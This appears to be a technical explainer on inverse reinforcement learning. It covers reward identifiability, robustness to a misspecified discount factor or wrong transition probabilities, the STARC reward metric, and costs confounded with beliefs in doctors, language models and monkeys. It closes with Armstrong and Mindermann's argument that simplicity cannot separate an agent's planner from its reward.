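| Analyst's model | When the inferred reward has the right optimal policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if the model is exactly right | Never |
| Boltzmann | If the agent sometimes takes every action, and its most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | Only if the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, with any precision |
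| Maximum causal entropy | If the agent acts like a maximum causal entropy agent whose reward has the same optimal policies | Only if the agent maximises causal entropy, with any α |

For the optimal-choice model, even the first guarantee requires an agent that sometimes takes every action that ties for best.

An error of any size in the precision is therefore harmless in both noisy models, because it only rescales the inferred reward. This holds even if the agent's precision depends on its reward, as long as the precision is the same in every state. If it varies between states, an analyst using the Boltzmann model still gets the optimal policies right but may get the rest of the ranking wrong.

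Even when the robot has lapses, the Boltzmann model also infers a reward that favours the right route on every menu the observer has seen, but this isn't guaranteed for new menus. When menu 1 was ten times larger, lapses led the observer to infer an energy weight of 0.53 instead of 0.60. The robot would usually accept a route that saves 1 unit of energy but takes 1.3 minutes longer, whereas her estimate implies that it should refuse.

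No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even if the analyst needs only the optimal policies. In 2023, Skalse and Abate thought that a nearly correct discount factor would probably give nearly correct optimal policies. To test this, they needed a way to measure how much two rewards differ.

### How far apart are two rewards?

In their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate reject the Euclidean distance that Hong and colleagues use. Suppose three routes have rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Multiplying these rewards by 100 moves them a Euclidean distance of 140 without changing the routes' ranking. But rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 are only 0.03 away from −0.01, 0 and 0.01, which rank the routes in the opposite order.

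They use a STARC metric instead, which compares rewards in three steps. From all the rewards that potential shaping and redistribution can make out of R, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Divide it by its length, unless it is zero, to get a standardised reward s(R). Then the distance is

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. By the formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards, and a right angle gives 0.71, although Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal.

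The metric also limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. If somebody switches from one policy to another because R₂ ranks it at least as high, the loss under R₁ is at most

U × (best return under R₁ − worst return under R₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. A similar lower bound ensures that a large distance always means that some such switch would be costly. Skalse and Abate cite proofs of both bounds, and of the fact that any other metric with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

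Hong and colleagues suggested an existing metric called EPIC as a possible improvement on Euclidean distance. Skalse and Abate also reject EPIC, because two rewards that differ only by redistribution can have an EPIC distance of almost 1 even though the standard behavioural models predict the same behaviour for both.

STARC suits an analyst who wants to know which policies the agent would prefer in a given environment, but it is less suitable for one who wants the weights. When the robot lapses, its estimated reward is at a STARC distance of only 0.002 from the true one on the two good menus, although the Euclidean error in the coefficients is 0.15. The STARC distance is the more sensible measure here, because almost all of that error is in the scale. But when the observer leaves out collision risk, the STARC distance is exactly zero even though her weights on energy and time are wrong, because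 those weights reproduce the robot's true preferences on those menus, including its dislike of the loading yard. She needs a distance that ignores scale, as STARC does, but compares the ratios between weights instead of the rankings in one environment.

### Nearly the same behaviour, opposite rewards

With a distance available, Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets the four conditions above with "are equivalent" replaced by "satisfy d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε". For the two noisy models, this is the case exactly when g differs from f and

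g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R, with d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε

In words, the real agent must behave exactly as the model predicts for an agent with a slightly different reward, t(R). This follows almost directly from the definition, because the analyst will infer t(R). Except in a problem with one state and two actions, the optimal-choice model is not robust to any misspecification once ε is small enough. This is because two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

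The exact condition is hard to check for a real agent, so Skalse and Abate also consider any process g whose policy is within a distance δ of the model f's policy for every reward. They prove that the inferred reward has an error of at most ε for every such g that produces only policies f can explain, if and only if f always gives policies more than δ apart for rewards more than ε apart. If every reward of some fixed length is possible, no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, has this property for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0.

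The reason is that some agents have very weak preferences. If the robot's weights were 100 times smaller, then in menu 1 it would choose route A 50.2% of the time, and a robot with the opposite preferences would choose it 49.8% of the time. An error of less than half a percentage point could make the observer mistake one robot for the other.

Requiring every reward to have a certain length doesn't remove the problem, because adding a large shaping term to each of two tiny, opposite rewards makes both long without affecting behaviour. An analyst can exclude such pairs by setting a minimum length for the reward after removing the shaping, which amounts to assuming that the agent's choices are not almost random. The theorem does not cover rewards restricted in this way.

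### Why a slightly wrong discount factor can matter

Skalse and Abate's result about discount factors is harder to dismiss. Suppose the analyst's model assumes a discount factor γ₁, the agent uses a different factor γ₂, and potential shaping with a model's own discount factor never changes the behaviour that model predicts. Then the analyst's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are. The result covers all three standard models and holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, whatever discount factor the STARC metric uses.

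To see why, take any reward and a state s that some policies enter more often than others. Shape the reward with γ₁, using a potential of X in state s and zero elsewhere. The agent now receives an extra γ₁X whenever it enters s and loses X when it leaves, one step later. A model that assumes γ₁ predicts the same behaviour as before. Judged with γ₂, however, the later loss is worth γ₂X at the time of entry, so each entry changes the return by (γ₁ − γ₂)X. Let n be the discounted number of times a policy enters s. Its return changes by

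(γ₁ − γ₂) X n

plus a constant that is the same for every policy. However small the gap between the discount factors, a large enough X makes this term outweigh the rest of the reward. Depending on the sign of X, the best policy then enters s as often as possible or as rarely as possible.

At least one of γ₁ and γ₂ differs from the discount factor used in the metric. If γ₁ differs, the analyst can't distinguish some rewards that are far apart, even when the analyst's model is correct. If γ₂ differs, agents with almost opposite rewards can behave identically, so the analyst gets the same estimate for both. When their rewards are almost 1 apart, that estimate must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

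For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and finish, or go through a middle room. It follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The analyst assumes γ = 0.91. Two possible true rewards are:

| | Entering the room | Leaving it one step later | Value of this route at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reward | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward with a loan | 902 | −1,000 | 2 | −8 |

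The second agent receives a loan of 900 and repays 1,000 one step later, which it considers a fair deal. Both agents choose the middle room 73% of the time, so the analyst infers the same reward for both. But at γ = 0.91, the middle room is the better choice under the simple reward and much the worse choice under the reward with a loan, so her estimate must be wrong about one of the agents.

Comparing the rewards at γ = 0.9 doesn't help her. The two agents now agree, but her model fits their choices equally well with a reward of −908 for entering the room and 1,000 for leaving it, since that route is worth −908 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 2 in her model. At γ = 0.9, the same route is worth −908 + 0.9 × 1,000 = −8, so she could conclude that the agents should avoid the room they usually choose.

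### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

Skalse and Abate prove the same kind of result for transition probabilities, using redistribution instead of shaping. If the analyst has the wrong transition probabilities for even one action in one state, by any amount, her model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

Their example is a grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other. The ground is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both give 0 for moves straight up or down.

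On slippery ground, trying to go right is worth 1 on average under either reward, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left is worth −1, and trying to go up or down is worth 0, so the two agents behave identically. On dry ground, where the agent always moves straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. An analyst who wrongly believes the ground is dry can't find a reward that is correct for both agents.

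This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, because there is nothing left to redistribute. Wrong transition probabilities can still cause errors, since a shaping term contains the average potential of the next state, which depends on those probabilities.

### Do these results apply to a few known features?

Besides the choice of distance, Skalse and Abate object to two assumptions in Hong and colleagues' theorems. The first is that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. The second is strong log-concavity, which Skalse and Abate call opaque. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and leave open how often strong log-concavity holds.

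Both objections are serious for an analyst who allows any reward. They are less serious if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, because she can then check whether the weights are identifiable, as in the corridor. In a logit model, she can also calculate c from the menus and a plausible range of weights. In sequential problems, she would have to check the curvature numerically, and it may be negative, as in the three-by-three grid.

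A short list of features also makes Skalse and Abate's own results less worrying. Their robustness conditions are worst-case, so a single pair of rewards can violate them even if the analyst would do well with almost every other reward. In the middle-room example, a gap of 0.01 in the discount factor produces an error of 10 only with a loan of 900. If no reward could be larger than 5, the route's values under the two discount factors could differ by at most 0.05.

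Small weights can also be robust to small changes in behaviour when there are few features. Suppose the weights are identifiable under a noisy model with known precision, and the analyst can set an upper limit and a positive lower limit on their overall size. The policy changes continuously with the weights, and no two sets of weights give the same policy, so a standard theorem implies that the weights also change continuously with the policy. For any error in the weights she is willing to accept, there is a threshold below which changes in behaviour can't cause a larger error. The theorem doesn't give this threshold, which may be too small to be useful when the menus are nearly parallel.

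Rust's bus study offers some evidence from a real agent. His estimates with a linear running cost hardly changed when he lowered the monthly discount factor to 0.98. In the invented garage, where the running cost could take any shape, lowering the discount factor from 0.9999 to 0.99 raises the estimated extra cost of running an old engine by about 13%. The analyst would want to know about an error of that size, but it is far from reversing the manager's estimated preferences.

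Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. In an extreme case from their 2023 paper, only one transition has a non-zero reward, and a wrong discount factor then does not change which policies are optimal. They also suggest asking whether the error is small with high probability when the true reward comes from a known distribution. But they point out that a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

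The robot's observer assumed that the reward depended only on energy and time. This assumption gave her a reasonably good c of 0.114, but it was false because the reward also depended on collisions. An analyst can refit her model with every discount factor and set of transition probabilities she finds plausible, and see how far the weights move. Refitting in this way would not have revealed that the observer's model lacked a column for collisions.

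## Diagnoses and steering tasks: costs confounded with beliefs

An observer can list everything an agent cares about and still infer the wrong weights, because agents often have to choose without knowing what will happen. For example, when a doctor suspects an illness, his diagnosis depends both on how he weighs a missed case against a false alarm and on how likely he thinks the illness is, but the observer sees only the diagnosis.

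Let p be the doctor's probability that the patient is ill, c_FN the cost of a missed case (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Diagnosing illness has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, and ruling it out has an expected cost of p × c_FN. The doctor should therefore diagnose illness when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a doctor diagnoses illness only in patients he thinks have at least a 0.2 probability of it, the ratio c_FN/c_FP is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so he weighs a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm. An observer who thinks a patient at that threshold has a 0.4 probability of illness would infer a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

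Watching more patients wouldn't help. By Bayes' rule, the odds of illness after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the test result. The doctor diagnoses illness when

odds before the test × strength of the result × c_FN/c_FP > 1

Doubling the odds of illness that a doctor assumes before the test changes his decisions in exactly the same way as doubling the cost he assigns to a missed illness relative to a false alarm. The observer therefore can't tell a doctor who overestimates how common the illness is from one who is more afraid of missing it.

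The error can be worse if the doctor can also defer, for example by referring the patient to a specialist at a cost of c_D. Suppose he rules out the illness when he thinks its probability is below 0.1, diagnoses it above 0.6 and defers in between. At each boundary, deferring has the same expected cost as the alternative, so c_D = 0.4c_FP and c_FN = 4c_FP. He believes that 10% of patients have the illness, but the observer thinks 23% do. She therefore places the boundaries at 0.23 and 0.80, and infers that c_D = 0.2c_FP and c_FN = 0.9c_FP. She concludes that he minds false alarms slightly more than missed cases.

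### Asking the agent what it believes

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, study agents that can state their probabilities. They describe a patient to a language model and ask how likely a condition is. In a separate prompt, they ask whether the model can make a decision about the patient, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model says it can't decide, they count this as deferring.

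Their four tasks concern structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The cases for the two adult conditions came from patient records, and the rest came from probability models that clinicians specified. The agents were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with either high or minimal reasoning.

Yamin and colleagues then fit a logit model based on each option's expected cost. As with the robot, the scale of the costs can't be identified, so they interpret only the ratios c_FN/c_FP and c_D/c_FP.

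The option to defer makes this model testable. The log-odds of diagnosing rather than ruling out illness are linear in p, and so are the log-odds of deferring rather than ruling it out. These two lines have four coefficients, but the model has only three costs. Suppose an agent acts on half the probability it reports. With only two options, the logit model would still fit perfectly, but the fitted cost ratio could be 1.5 instead of the true 4. With deferral, no set of three costs would fit. However, this test relies on the logit form. If an agent always takes the option with the lowest expected cost, its choices reveal only two boundaries, and two cost ratios can match them whatever the agent believes.

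### How well the costs describe the decisions

Yamin and colleagues measure how often a model's decision was the cheapest one, given its probability and a set of costs. They do this for costs fitted to its decisions and for costs that the model reported when asked. They also repeat the decisions with a probability in the prompt, either the model's own earlier answer or a reference value from the patient data or the clinicians' models:

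| | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in prompt | Fitted costs, reference probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

When asked, the models often rated a missed case as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general didn't reliably help.

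The comparison slightly favours the fitted costs, because they are scored on the same decisions they were fitted to. A bigger problem is that some models almost always deferred. A very low deferral cost reproduces that behaviour, but the decisions then reveal little about how the model weighs missed cases against false alarms. On the diabetes task, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% with fitted costs and 0% with its reported costs, which suggests that it gave nearly every patient the same answer. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the cost ratios are meaningful, unless the model's decisions vary between patients.

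### Can the observer trust the stated probabilities?

The estimates also depend on whether the models act on the probabilities they state. Yamin and colleagues added random noise to these probabilities, changing them by about 10% on average, and the median cost ratios moved by at most 2.5%. Averaging five answers for each patient moved these ratios by less than 2%. This is good evidence against one kind of error, independent noise in the stated probabilities. Such noise makes decisions look less sensitive to beliefs, and the scale of the costs can absorb much of that effect, as it did with most of the robot's lapses.

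Yamin and colleagues also consider two tests of whether a stated probability works as a belief. If the probability contains all the model's information about the illness, an observer who already has it shouldn't predict the decision any better after learning whether the patient was ill. And a higher probability should never make the model less likely to diagnose illness rather than rule it out. For three of the four agents, probabilities from the simple prompt did better on the first test than those from a prompt that also specified costs, so they used the simple prompt for their main results.

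None of these checks would detect an agent that reports a probability of 0.4 whenever it acts on 0.2. If the agent distorts all its probabilities consistently and preserves their order, the reported values contain the same information as the ones it acts on, so it passes both tests. Averaging repeated answers doesn't remove the distortion either.

Changing the prompt is a stricter test because it can shift the answers systematically. When the decision prompt specified costs, Yamin and colleagues fitted the implied costs twice, once with the probabilities from each kind of prompt. The median difference in c_FN/c_FP was between 0.12 and 0.20 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but 0.59 for Llama. Both kinds of prompt could still distort the answers in the same way.

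### When a new belief seems to bring new costs

If costs and beliefs are separable, the costs stay the same when the beliefs change. An observer could then predict what a model would do with better information by keeping its fitted costs and replacing its probabilities. Yamin and colleagues tested this by giving the model the reference probabilities and comparing the predicted drop in losses from its decisions with the actual drop.

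The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26, so larger predicted improvements tended slightly to go with smaller actual ones. When Yamin and colleagues refitted the costs to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Part of that rise is unsurprising, because the refitted costs came from the same decisions whose losses they were supposed to predict. But the earlier negative correlation shows that the original costs didn't carry over to the new decisions. With a probability in the prompt, the models behaved as if the cost of deferring had risen relative to the cost of a wrong diagnosis.

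Yamin and colleagues conclude that supplying a probability changes a model's effective preferences as well as its beliefs. Alternatively, the models may not have been acting on their stated probabilities. The implied costs also changed substantially when the prompt contained only the model's own earlier answer, and repeating that number should have changed nothing if the model had already been using it.

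Suppose, for example, that the observer tells the doctor her probabilities and he believes them. On her scale, his boundaries move from 0.23 and 0.80 to 0.1 and 0.6, because he now applies his usual boundaries to her numbers. Although his costs haven't changed, she would infer that his cost of deferring has doubled, from 0.2c_FP to 0.4c_FP, and that he has become much more afraid of missed cases.

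Both explanations undermine the baseline estimates. If preferences depend on the prompt, no single set of costs describes the model. If the model acts on a belief other than the stated one, the estimated costs partly measure the difference between the two. An experimenter could learn more by attaching many probabilities to the same patient, fitting costs to some of the decisions, and using those costs to predict the rest. Accurate predictions would show that the costs are stable when the experimenter supplies the probability, but not that they apply when the model has to form its own.

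Supplying costs instead of probabilities gave more predictable results. If the observer assumed that a model would adopt the requested costs exactly, predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. When the costs were refitted to the new decisions, the correlation was 0.91, although this result is circular in the same way as before. The implied ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but some fell short, some overshot and a minority moved the wrong way. A mismatch could mean either that the model hadn't adopted the costs or that the fit had estimated them incorrectly.

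### Food in a box

Animals can't report the probabilities they assign, so neuroscientists try to infer their beliefs and costs together. In inverse rational control, the observer assumes that the animal acts optimally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The animal faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which it gets only noisy clues about the state and has to act on its beliefs.

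*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) simulates an agent that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable clue to whether it holds food. Opening a box costs 0.3, moving one step between locations costs 0.2 and food is worth 1. At one box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the agent believes these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1.

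In a simplified version, the agent has just emptied the box, ignores the colours and opens the box again as soon as the immediate expected reward exceeds the cost. By its own model, the probability of food is 0.20 after one step and 0.34 after two, so it opens the box after two. An observer who knows the agent's beliefs can infer that opening costs between 0.20 and 0.34. An observer who uses the true rates would calculate probabilities of 0.15 and 0.27 and infer a cost between them, which excludes the true cost of 0.3.

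The waiting time alone can't determine both the cost and the rates. In the full task, the agent also decides when to travel and rest, and how much to trust the colours, so its beliefs and costs affect different decisions in different ways. Wu and colleagues report recovering both the agent's model of the world and its rewards. They let the observer see the same colours as the agent, which makes the agent's beliefs easier to reconstruct.

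### Poor eyesight or little effort?

Costs and beliefs are harder to separate when an agent follows a moving dot with its hand. Suppose that at each step, the agent moves its estimate of the dot's position part of the way towards what it sees, and its hand part of the way towards the estimate. Agent A distrusts its eyes, so it moves its estimate only 20% of the way, but it moves its hand 50% of the way. Agent B trusts its eyes but dislikes effort, so it moves its estimate 50% of the way and its hand 20%.

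If the dot jumps 10 cm, both agents' hands have moved 1.0 cm after two steps, 2.3 cm after three and 3.6 cm after four. The agents' average responses stay identical at every later step, because swapping the two percentages doesn't affect them. The observer could tell the agents apart by nudging the hand instead of the dot. If the agents see their own hands clearly, A corrects half of the error at each step and B corrects a fifth.

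*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* addresses this problem in experiments where people track a moving target. Earlier analyses ignored variability in hand movement and found larger perceptual thresholds than traditional experiments do. The paper estimates perceptual uncertainty, variability of action, the cost of effort and beliefs about the target's motion together. It also points out that noise sets a minimum tracking error, which an agent can't reduce by caring less about effort. It calculates the joint uncertainty of each pair of parameters on simulated data, which would show whether any two trade off against each other.

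An agent sometimes takes a detour to see better. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* examines this in a simulated space with a light, where the agent's observations of its own position get noisier the further it is from the light.

In this 2023 paper, the agent has to finish at a target some way from the light. It may first move towards the light to find out its own position, or because its cost function penalises distance from the light. An observer who assumes that the agent always knows its position can attribute the detour only to the penalty. The paper concludes that the observer has to model the agent's beliefs to infer the right cause.

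### Monkeys and fireflies

The best-known test of inverse rational control is a task in which a monkey steers through a virtual world to a target, the "firefly". According to *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex*, the target is visible for 300 milliseconds. The monkey then steers with a joystick to where it remembers the target being, and gets a drop of juice if it stops within 0.6 metres of the target. The world has no landmarks, so the monkey has to work out its position from how the ground seems to flow past.

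In an example session from *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices*, the distance a monkey travelled rose by about 0.90 metres for each extra metre to the target. A monkey that stops 10% short of a distant target may believe that the joystick moves it 11% faster than it does. It may be saving effort, since stopping 0.4 metres short of a target 4 metres away still earns juice. Or it may be unsure of the distance and lean towards the average distance of past targets. The first explanation involves the monkey's assumed dynamics, the second its costs and the third its noise.

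In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) warn that inferring rewards and dynamics together is ill-posed in general, although a sufficiently constrained model can make it solvable. In tests on simulated agents, they recovered how strongly the controls move the agent and how noisy its movement is, but not its costs. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the true values almost always fell within the 95% confidence intervals.

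In a 2020 paper with the same title, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues infer the rewards as well. They train a neural network to act well under any combination of rewards, noise and assumed dynamics in a chosen range. They then search for the combination that makes the agent's recorded movements most probable, averaging over what the agent might have seen. With 500 simulated trials of 5 to 15 time points each, the estimates closely matched the true parameters.

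Kwon and colleagues report no trade-offs between parameters, but they compare each estimate with its true value separately, which wouldn't reveal whether errors in two parameters tend to cancel. They fix the discount factor at 0.99, so the test doesn't show whether patience is confounded with costs, as it was for Rust. The simulated agents were also rational in the sense the method assumes. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to real data doesn't imply that the animal belongs to the assumed family of agents.

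*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) reports the first application to experimental data. The fitted model captured a monkey's behaviour and implied that the monkey valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side, and that it changed how much it relied on its senses when the controls behaved unexpectedly. The preference for targets straight ahead could be real, but a model that understated the effort or uncertainty of turning might produce the same result. Changing the size of the juice reward while leaving the controls alone would help separate these explanations, because it should affect the monkey's incentives but not its beliefs about how it moves.

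### Known goals, unknown world model

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that maximises a known utility according to its world model, its beliefs about what causes what. They assume the agent is grounded, meaning that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. It may be wrong about what would happen in other environments.

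In the example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The observer wants to predict its choice for patients who also take a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure anyway. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 works for half.

The data don't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were good. The system could therefore believe that, with the second drug, treatment 1 would work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. Treatment 1's advantage could be anything from −0.4 to +0.8. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that agree on all the original data. In one, treatment 1 is better by 0.6, and in the other, treatment 0 is better by 0.4. Watching the system for longer in the original environment wouldn't show which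 one it uses.

The observer can make the prediction if the new situation was common enough in the original environment. If 80% of patients had good blood pressure and the success rates stayed the same, treatment 1 would work for at least 80% of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 60%. The observer could then rule out treatment 0. In this example, she needs more than two thirds of patients to have good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind. When the condition fails for a decision, some world model that fits the behaviour makes that decision optimal in the new environment.

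These limits apply even though the observer has unlimited data, knows the utility and is right that the agent optimises. If she also had to infer the utility, the range of possible behaviour could only widen. Bellot and colleagues argue that people who want AI systems to behave predictably need to design or infer their world models. They also show that an observer can't learn from behaviour alone whether a system considers its own decisions harmful or unfair.

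### How much did the agent know that the records don't show?

An agent may also appear to make mistakes because it acts on information the observer lacks. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the records leave it out, standard IRL may rate B as better and count the doctors as wrong 25% of the time. Fitting a Boltzmann model would give a mild preference for B, with log-odds of 1.1 for every patient, although the doctors strongly prefer A for some patients and B for the rest.

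Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing for the recorded actions to look nearly optimal, without trying to reconstruct that information. They first fit one reward function to all the patients using the recorded data and hold it fixed. They then give each patient's record its own correction to the reward and find the smallest corrections that explain the remaining actions. They count each correction once per patient rather than once per decision, because a single hidden fact can explain many decisions.

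The scale of a reward is confounded with precision, so Benac and colleagues keep the precision fixed when they compare the size of the corrections. Their experiments included navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and intensive-care records. They report that the corrections grew in proportion to the amount of missing information and changed little when unimportant features were missing.

The method assumes that the doctors are competent. If a doctor chose wrongly because he was tired, the correction for that patient would look like missing information. A large total therefore means either that the records are incomplete or that the doctors made many mistakes, and an analyst needs outside evidence to decide which.

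A small total correction doesn't prove that the records are complete. The corrections explain why people acted differently in situations that look the same in the data, so they miss a hidden factor that is present every time a given recorded situation occurs. For example, Route A in menu 2 always crosses the delivery robot's loading yard, so a flexible reward function would include the risk of collision in the route's reward, and the method would need no correction for it.

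## When the agent's decision procedure is unknown too

Every observer so far has assumed that her agent follows the Boltzmann rule, plans a few steps ahead, or acts optimally on beliefs that might be false. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how the agent makes decisions. They call the procedure that turns the agent's reward into behaviour its planner. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy p(R), and it includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. It plays the same role as the behavioural model f, but the observer now has to infer it as well as the reward.

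Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer the agent's complete policy π and a full description of the environment, so she can predict everything the agent will do and would learn nothing from watching it longer. She only has to split the policy into a planner p and a reward R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

### Three explanations of one walk

Suppose the agent in the corridor steps right from positions 0 and 1 and stays at position 2. The only feature is its present position. At least three kinds of agent would behave like this:

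| Planner | Weight on position | Where the agent wants to be |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the plan with the highest return | 1 | At the far end |
| Anti-rational: picks the plan with the lowest return | −1 | At position 0 |
| Indifferent: steps right twice and stays, whatever its reward | Any number | Anywhere |

The anti-rational agent dislikes the far end but always picks its worst plan, which is to get there quickly and stay. A helper who knew each agent's true objective and decision procedure would leave the first agent at the far end and carry the anti-rational agent back to position 0.

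In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward. This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential shaping, which never changes how an agent ranks its plans in the original environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result of Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that no plan, however cautious, does tolerably well under every reward. Whatever the observer does, under some reward she loses at least half of the largest amount anyone could lose in that environment.

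The half arises because a plan's loss under R and its loss under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under R, so one of them must be at least half the gap. In the corridor, under the first reward, walking from position 0 to the far end has a return of 17.1, staying put has a return of 0, and stopping at position 1 has a return of 9. An observer who hedges by stopping at position 1 loses 8.1 if the agent likes the far end and 9 if the agent dislikes it.

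### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

Theorems like this one, known as no-free-lunch theorems, usually lose their force once people prefer simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but a scientist will draw a smooth one. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the same preference, Occam's razor, would reject the strange planners. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Their proof has three steps:

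1. Take the simplest pair compatible with the policy. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy.
2. Another short addition turns the policy into any of three degenerate pairs. One is the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Another is a greedy planner, which maximises its immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The last reverses the signs of both the greedy planner and its reward.
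3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a constant c longer than the simplest compatible pair.

The reversal works for any pair of planner p and reward R. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the original policy. So for any reasonable account of what a person wants, there is another of almost the same length in which she wants the exact opposite.

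The constant c is there because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but this amount can be arbitrarily large. A language could even use the single symbol 0 for the reasonable pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which the additions lengthen a program by at most c bits, and they leave how small c should be to intuition.

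Even when c is small, the pairs can differ greatly in probability. The usual simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. If the reasonable pair were the simplest, the degenerate pairs could be within 20 bits of it and still be very improbable.

With the reversed pair, even the order can depend on the language. The anti-rational agent's reward is, apart from a constant, its distance from the far end, and it minimises this reward. Researchers who study arm movements would also describe the rational agent as minimising its distance from the far end, but they would call the distance a cost. The program that generates the walk need not specify whether the distance is a reward or a cost.

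Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that any reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how large a person's biases are. In an experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, so a reasonable pair would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because they imply that the agent is always perfectly right or always equally wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes.

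This part of the argument is weaker. A person's policy is very complex, and every degenerate pair has to contain all of it. If the shortest program for the policy worked by applying a reasonable planner to a reasonable reward, the degenerate pairs would contain that program too and be slightly longer. The conjecture therefore holds only if the shortest program works in some other way. This is plausible, since a brain may not have separate parts for wanting and planning, but it has not been proven.

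The problem remains even if we count a program's running time as well as its length, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy it contains. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other two degenerate pairs can also be fast if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.

### What this means for weights on known features

An observer who knows the features can rule out some of these pairs. Suppose the corridor's features are position and the energy used by each step. Whatever the weights, stepping left or right from position 1 gives the same immediate reward, so a greedy planner would not prefer stepping right. This rules out the greedy pair and its reversal. The indifferent planner remains possible with any weights, and so does the reversal of the rational pair, because −w is also a set of weights. In their study of arm movements, Berret and colleagues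 did not allow negative weights on costs, which would rule out such a reversal. This assumption is mild, but they did not derive it from the movements.

The ratio between the weights is harder to protect. The delivery robot puts a weight of 0.6 on energy and 0.4 on time. Suppose another robot has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, but its planner counts every minute as half a minute. Its log-odds of choosing route A are

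0.6 ΔE + 0.8 × 0.5 ΔT

This is the first robot's formula, so the two robots choose identically from every possible menu. The second robot's weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.43 for energy and 0.57 for time.

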